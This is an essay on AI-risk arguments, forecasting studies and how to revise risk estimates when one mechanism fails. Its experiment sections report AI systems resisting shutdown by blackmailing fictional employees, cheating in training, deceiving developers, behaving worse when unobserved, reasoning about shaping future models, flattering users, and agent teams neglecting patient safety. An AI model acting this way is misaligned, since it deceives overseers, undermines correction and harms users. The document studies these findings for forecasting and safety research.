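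Barnett and colleagues think developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares believe there will be only one try, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill people would succeed. S.K. supports them with a fictional scenario in which developers keep improving their AI until one version hides its misalignment. Repeated testing can't fix faults that testers miss. The scenario isn't evidence that models will hide faults, but Amodei reports some relevant tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that Anthropic was testing it, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered it internally so that it believed nobody was evaluating it.

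### Nine agents and a sepsis program

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that found a mechanism not prominent in Carlsmith's or Amodei's argument. The experiment gave the same jobs to single AI agents and to teams of nine. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while costing no more than $1,000 a patient on average.

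The test used 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 of those cases and treating nobody else would already cost $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and saving money.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents on five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, all running on the same model. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

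Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to four points, so they accounted for 84% of it. Srinivasan and colleagues call the mechanism diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the job and often ignored problems elsewhere or left them to others, even when a single agent would have stepped in.

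The adjustment alone can't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap, because something else might have affected both the testing and the results. There is stronger evidence from appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This raised the teams' scores by 26 points, and the same behaviours accounted for about three quarters of the gain. Adding a written safety specification worked even more reliably. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help.

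The explanation fits a second task less well. When the agents built a news recommender, teams chose more misinformation than single agents did, by only three points for Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points for the other models. The three behaviours consistently explained part of this gap only for Opus 4.7. All five models came from one company, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

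These agents failed by doing too little outside their assigned work, which is the opposite of the danger described in the power-seeking argument, so the remedies could conflict. A safety lead that can change anything helps against diffusion of responsibility, but someone worried about power-seeking would want to limit that agent's authority. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because unrequested initiative can also be unsafe.

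### Blackmail, cheating and self-image

Amodei describes three experiments on Claude but gives no figures for how often the misconduct occurred. In one, Claude deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees after receiving training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. In another, researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Models from other major developers often did the same.

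In the third case, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, which Amodei attributes to Claude deciding that it was a "bad person". The wider misbehaviour stopped when researchers instead told Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

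This last experiment best distinguishes the mechanisms. An AI that misbehaved only because misbehaviour was useful would have had the same incentives under either instruction. The change in wording should matter mainly if the model was learning what kind of character it was, as Amodei's account of personas suggests.

Critics say that such experiments trap models in situations that practically call for bad behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers haven't noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. His answer is stronger for the cheating experiment than for the blackmail experiment, which relied on an invented office and may partly show that the model recognised a familiar plot.

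Two findings from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, concern goals more directly. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the goals in GPT-5's instructions significantly affected how it deceived people in tests. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape future models, apparently to protect goals that it thinks its developers want.

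| Conduct in tests | Mechanism it favours | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Teams write less safe sepsis programs | Diffusion of responsibility | Some other effect of dividing the work |
| Claude undermines a company it has learned is evil | Moral ideas learned from training text | It was following the story its training data implied |
| Models use blackmail to avoid shutdown | Power-seeking | A role learned from fiction |
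| Cheating spreads to other misconduct | A learned persona | The two instructions differed in some other way |
| GPT-5's deception depends on its stated goals | Pursuit of goals | Following instructions too literally |
| GLM-5.3 considers its effect on future models | Scheming, which would need this ability | An attempt to stay aligned |

None of these experiments harmed anyone. The sepsis patients were entries in a data set, and the blackmailed employees were fictional. The results can support or weaken a step in a proposed mechanism, but a grader shouldn't count any of them as a harm that has occurred.

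Researchers still rely mostly on verbal arguments when they debate why training produces such traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. Researchers could use such measurements to test Amodei's account and the power-seeking argument on the same models.

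### Harm outside the tests

Some of the failures on Yudkowsky and Soares's list reached the public. Grok made antisemitic remarks to users, and ChatGPT flattered users after an update. The most serious item is their claim that chatbots have driven people to delusion, psychosis and suicide. A grader would need an entry on causation, as for television, because people who are already unwell may spend more time talking to chatbots.

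If the chatbots did cause some of this harm, flattery was probably part of the mechanism. S.K. suggests that GPT-4o learned to flatter people because flattery earned their approval during training. That would be a badly chosen reward, like the one that led an agent to put a bucket over its head, and this explanation doesn't require a desire for power or an alien mind. Barnett and colleagues also accept that flattery and cheating are real risks, and they think the most plausible future dangers have precedents like these.

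Deaths among users are also a different class of harm from those Carlsmith forecast, which were a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking and the disempowerment of humanity. Such deaths are closer to the first stage of Amodei's warning, in which AI harms individuals on a small scale. But Yudkowsky and Soares published their list before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was describing something people already feared had happened and can't earn credit for predicting it.

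## Revising an AI risk estimate when one mechanism fails

Suppose someone expects AI systems to seek power and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 13%. She then reads David Thorstad's criticism of the argument for power-seeking and changes her mind about it. She should lower her estimate, because part of it came from power-seeking, but not to zero unless power-seeking was all she feared. How far she should lower it depends on her other reasons and on how much they have in common with the one that failed.

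### A worked estimate

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI systems are hard to control. If they are, she sees four independent routes to catastrophe. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Chance, if systems are hard to control |
|---|---|
| AI systems seek power | 12% |
| A model develops a hostile character | 6% |
| Teams of agents neglect dangers that nobody assigned to them | 6% |
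| Anything else | 4% |

The chance of at least one of these is one minus the chance of escaping all four, so her total is

0.5 × (1 − 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.96) = 12.7%

If she now rules out power-seeking, the 0.88 becomes 1 and the total falls by 5.1 points, to 7.6%. The drop is smaller than 6 points (half of 12%) because in some futures where power-seeking causes a catastrophe, another route would have caused one anyway.

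| What changes | Total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.7% |
| Power-seeking falls from 12% to 3% | 8.9% |
| Power-seeking falls to zero | 7.6% |
| Power-seeking falls to zero, and the chance that systems are hard to control falls to 30% | 4.6% |
| Power-seeking falls to zero, and the other three routes become half as likely | 3.9% |

The right total depends on why the power-seeking mechanism failed. Alexander Turner's criticism of counting arguments removes a reason to expect scheming but does not bear on how well developers can control a model, so a reader who accepts it should stay near 7.6%. But a finding that training reliably gives models the character their developers want would count against both power-seeking and the shared premise that systems are hard to control. To lower the probability of that premise from 50% to 30%, the finding would have to be 2.3 times as likely if systems are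 easy to control as if they are hard to control.

People who list many arguments for worrying about AI can easily overlook what the arguments share. Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identifies at least six, and calls them distinct because a person can believe any one of them without the others. But it says they overlap a good deal. Someone who treated them as six independent arguments would overestimate how hard the overall case is to refute.

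Some routes to catastrophe don't depend on the shared premise. If our reader also sees a 2% chance that people will cause a catastrophe by misusing AI they control, her total starts at 14.4%. If she then rules out power-seeking and lowers the premise's probability to 30%, her total falls to 6.5%.

### Revision and rescue

If she drops the power-seeking story and then thinks of a new one, the new story should take its probability from the 4% she already assigns to "anything else", which covers stories she hadn't thought of. Her total then stays at 7.6% unless she also has new evidence for the story, because describing it in detail doesn't make it more likely. If she instead assigned it 12%, she would be back at 12.7%, and if she did this every time, no criticism could ever lower her estimate.

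*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) starts from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which assumed that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in a sudden jump. The book's argument depended on this jump, which would let a single system overpower all its rivals and leave developers no chance to learn by trial and error. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later argued, without assuming a jump, that human values could gradually lose their influence if companies deploy misaligned systems throughout the economy. Other people proposed dangers unrelated to misalignment, such as misuse and war between great powers.

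Adamczewski notes that the newer arguments were generally less detailed and that the harms they described were rarely existential. So anyone who dropped the argument from a jump but kept the same probability of extinction needed to explain why. But it isn't clear that many people did this. One reader of Adamczewski's summary suggested that the people who feared misuse had done so all along and had only recently joined the field. Another reader thought that many who cited the jump had never considered it likely, only likely enough to prepare for.

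A new mechanism is a legitimate revision if it has its own evidence and rules out something observable. If its only merit is that it leads to the old conclusion, it is a rescue. A legitimate revision can still be wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later explained Mercury's odd orbit with another unseen planet, called Vulcan, which astronomers sought for decades and never found. Both proposals were legitimate because a telescope could refute them, whereas claiming that Vulcan was always behind the Sun would have been a rescue.

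Barnett and colleagues say that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares neither anticipated language models nor predicted that systems with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, but then insisted that their theory had been compatible with these developments all along. A grader can check this charge against what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote beforehand, just as one can check H. G. Wells's 1921 preface against his 1908 novel.

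When one mechanism is refuted, the estimate should still include the risk from the others. In the worked estimate, 60% of the risk remains after power-seeking is removed.

According to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a cyberattack on the grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. This is a good reason to lower the probability that AI causes that much damage through the grid, although GovAI found no single technical obstacle that rules it out. It gives little reason to doubt that AI could do $100 billion of damage in some other way.

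### Crying wolf

Some people think this arithmetic is unnecessary because warnings about new technologies are usually wrong. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once expected trains and electricity to end the world. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that people are starting to discount warnings about AI in particular because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended.

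Ioan Marc Jones (2026) argues in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that technology companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, and that the talk hides everyday harms such as copyright theft. That may be their motive, but the evidence of past failures includes promises, such as Bill Gates's in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's that a man would walk on Mars within ten. We can't use broken promises to estimate how often warnings fail.

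Defenders of the AI warnings replied in 2025 that few earlier scares concerned extinction. There is no sign that experts expected railways or electric wires to wipe out humanity, though some Victorians feared railway madness and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their wires after a lineman died on them in public. In 2008 a man sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he thought it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but physicists had checked and disagreed. Many leading AI researchers, by contrast, take the danger of extinction seriously.

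This is right about trains, but Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, gives better counterexamples. After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Shortly after the Second World War, Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was near and unavoidable. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. These were prominent people who feared something much closer to extinction than railway madness, and they were far too confident. However, they were forecasting what governments would do with weapons that already existed, so their failure is only loosely relevant to whether developers can control AI.

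The record of extinction forecasts also can't include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. Every such forecast on record is therefore either a false alarm or still open, however dangerous the world has been. This excuses a lack of correct forecasts only for extinction, since many people would survive to grade a forecast that AI will kill a million people.

A few safe years don't refute a modest probability either. Jones quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as giving a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in roughly the next ten years. Suppose a grader considers 10% and zero equally plausible. If the ten years pass safely, the chance that Hubinger's figure was right falls from 50% to 47% (0.9 / 1.9). Survival would therefore be little reason to accuse Hubinger of crying wolf, but it would also hardly test his forecast, so it is reasonable to ask him for others that could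 prove wrong sooner.

Critics also complain that people who warn about AI take credit for their hits and forget their misses. The complaint is fair, because someone who lists every conceivable failure will seem prescient when half of them happen. The remedy is to score the whole list, as with the school inspector's pamphlet. Some supposed misses don't belong on the list, though. OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, so the absence of a global catastrophe doesn't prove it wrong. Similarly, a proposal to regulate models above a certain size isn't a forecast that those models will be catastrophic.

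### What the earlier cases can transfer

The cases from railways to television are better evidence about how people reason than about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A planner today can learn from the British officials who based their casualty estimates on about two dozen tons of bombs, or from the reformers whose belief that smells caused disease led to sewage in London's drinking water. But we can't get a base rate for extinction from these cases, because none of them came close to it.

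They also left people time to correct their mistakes. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to do the same. They think AI systems will go through a middle stage in which they resemble Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* includes the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" among three common arguments against worrying about extinction.

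But people don't always use the time they have. The United States didn't start removing lead from petrol in earnest until the 1970s, about half a century after Yandell Henderson's warning. Two readers of Adamczewski's summary raised the same problem with AI. One imagined decades of worsening accidents while countries argued over what to do. The other suggested that a slightly misaligned system might be useful enough for people to keep it. So the estimate needs a separate probability that people will correct a fault in time, and the historical cases support a figure well below 100%.

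### What would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for early signs that would change people's estimates of AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff of the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement, so neither group represented experts in general.

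Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years, before 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

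Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate what a useful crux looks like. A worried person who puts the catastrophe at 25% names an event that has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she rises to 29.7%. The two must average out at her present estimate, and they do:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Knowing the answer to the crux would improve her log score by about 0.04 bits on average. That is about 5% of the 0.81 bits she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

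A question can be valuable to each side without reducing their disagreement. The worried group mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI seeking power in practice. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a convergent crux if two people can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if they can expect to disagree more.

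The two groups were much closer on a broader class of harm. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a halving of the population or very low well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and scale. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

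The institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, lists how the cruxes relate to one another as an open question, which the study didn't address. If evaluators find AI seeking power, they will probably also find that it can write and deploy other AI systems. A person who updated fully on each finding would count some of the same evidence twice, as our reader would if she forgot that her routes share a premise.

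### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of producing better questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person described increasingly strong warning signs on the way to human extinction from AI by 2100, and said how much each sign would change their estimate of that risk. The researchers turned the signs into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimate of the risk.

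The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The table shows the share of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction that learning the answer to each question would remove on average.

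| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or free movement by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Developers spend over $5 million trying to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Best of the popular questions, on whether an alignment project succeeds | 0.28% |

The best question is about a harm and leaves the mechanism almost open, while the question about disabling an AI tests power-seeking directly. A forecaster needs both kinds. The scores are rough because they come from eight people who spent a minute or less on each judgement about very small probabilities. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has put ten of the questions to the public, and the responses may eventually show whether people update as they said they would.

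Evidence can resolve most of a disagreement about one step in a mechanism while leaving the harm in dispute. In a pilot survey, METR (2025), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. If AI first outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so that result would remove most of the disagreement. But the groups still disagreed widely about whether faster progress would lead to extreme events in society, even when asked to assume a tenfold acceleration.

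### Later results

In 2022 the institute ran a larger tournament on risks to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. These forecasters were mostly reassuring about AI, so the complaint about forgotten misses applies to both sides.

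Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks such as extinction. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are therefore a weak reason to adopt the experts' estimates of catastrophe. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, found that experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical forecasts of how much AI will change society by 2040. Superforecasters had raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts had over the previous nine months.

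*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's survey of May and June 2026, asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The mechanisms respondents mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

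The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. We can't compare these figures directly with the 20% and 0.12% from 2023, because the participants and the harm class were different. But they show how much an estimate of harm can depend on one earlier condition, which a single total would have hidden.

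### Writing an AI forecast that someone can grade

Anyone making a forecast now can avoid most of the problems that old texts cause by giving the harm its own entry, with a threshold, a final date and a probability, but no cause. RAND's forecasting site has asked about a cyberattack on critical infrastructure in a G20 country, but the attack counted only if it used AI substantially. If the answer is no, a reader can't tell whether there was no attack or there was one without substantial use of AI. A second question that counted attacks with or without AI would show which.

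The forecaster should then divide 100% among the possible mechanisms, assuming the harm occurs. One entry has to be "other mechanism", which records how likely the forecaster thought an unlisted mechanism was. It also limits how much probability can be assigned to an explanation invented afterwards.

Someone who fears extinction should also forecast a smaller disaster that would leave people alive to score the forecast, as Carlsmith did when he estimated the chance of a trillion dollars of damage. The two invented forecasts below use the survey's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion.

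| Entry | Forecaster who fears power-seeking | Forecaster who fears neglect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event above the threshold by the end of 2035 | 40% | 40% |
| Mechanism, if it happens: AI seeks power | 50% | 5% |
| Mechanism: agents neglect dangers nobody assigned to them | 10% | 50% |
| Mechanism: people misuse AI | 20% | 25% |
| Other mechanism | 20% | 20% |
| Early sign by the end of 2028: more capable models resist shutdown more often, in tests they don't recognise | 70% | 25% |

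The two forecasters agree about the harm, so the early sign can separate them but the harm score can't. If the sign appears, the evidence favours the forecaster who fears power-seeking by 2.8 to 1 (0.70 / 0.25). If it doesn't, the evidence favours the other forecaster by 2.5 to 1 (0.75 / 0.30). Either way, both learn something seven years before the final date, without anyone having to be hurt first.

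An early sign that both forecasters expect would be useless here, however alarming it looked. METR's forecasters thought a test of day-long research tasks would be useless for this reason, since they already expected AI to beat it by 2027. Each of the two forecasters should also say in advance how the early sign would change the 40%. Otherwise, someone surprised in 2028 can claim that the surprise doesn't change their estimate.

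### Which precautions depend on one mechanism

Our reader may have supported some precautions mainly because she expected AI to seek power. If she sorts the precautions she supported by the mechanism each was meant to address, she can see which ones to reconsider.

| Precaution | AI seeks power | AI develops a hostile character | Agents neglect dangers | People misuse AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual backups for hospitals, power grids and banks | Some help | Some help | Yes | Yes |
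| Reporting of serious incidents | Unless the AI hides them | Unless the AI hides them | Yes | Yes |
| Power to withdraw a model from use | Unless the AI can resist | Unless the AI can resist | Yes | Unless people have copies |
| Limits on what each agent can change | Yes | Yes | May make it worse | Some help |
| A safety lead who can change anything | May make it worse | May make it worse | Yes | No |
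| Tests for hidden goals | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| Removing weapons knowledge from training data | A little | A little | No | Yes |

Backups and incident reports remain useful even if any one predicted mechanism turns out to be wrong. They would also help with the infrastructure errors and cyberattacks that the institute's forecasters mentioned most often. They are least effective against an AI working against people, so anyone who still takes that possibility seriously will want some of the narrower measures too.

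Revising the estimate for one mechanism can change which precaution she should buy. Suppose a general precaution prevents 30% of the risk from every mechanism, while tests for hidden goals cost the same and prevent 90% of the risk from power-seeking but none of the rest. At her original estimate, the tests remove 4.6 percentage points of risk and the general precaution removes 3.8, so she should buy the tests. If criticism leads her to lower her estimate for power-seeking from 12% to 3%, the tests remove only 1.1 points and the general precaution removes 2.7. She should then move her money to the general precaution, although her total risk estimate has fallen only from 12.7% to 8.9%.

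Governments have begun to use one of the broader measures. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute had just asked its panel how likely it was that a major government would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, and the median answer was 50%. The US order didn't count because both models had already been released.
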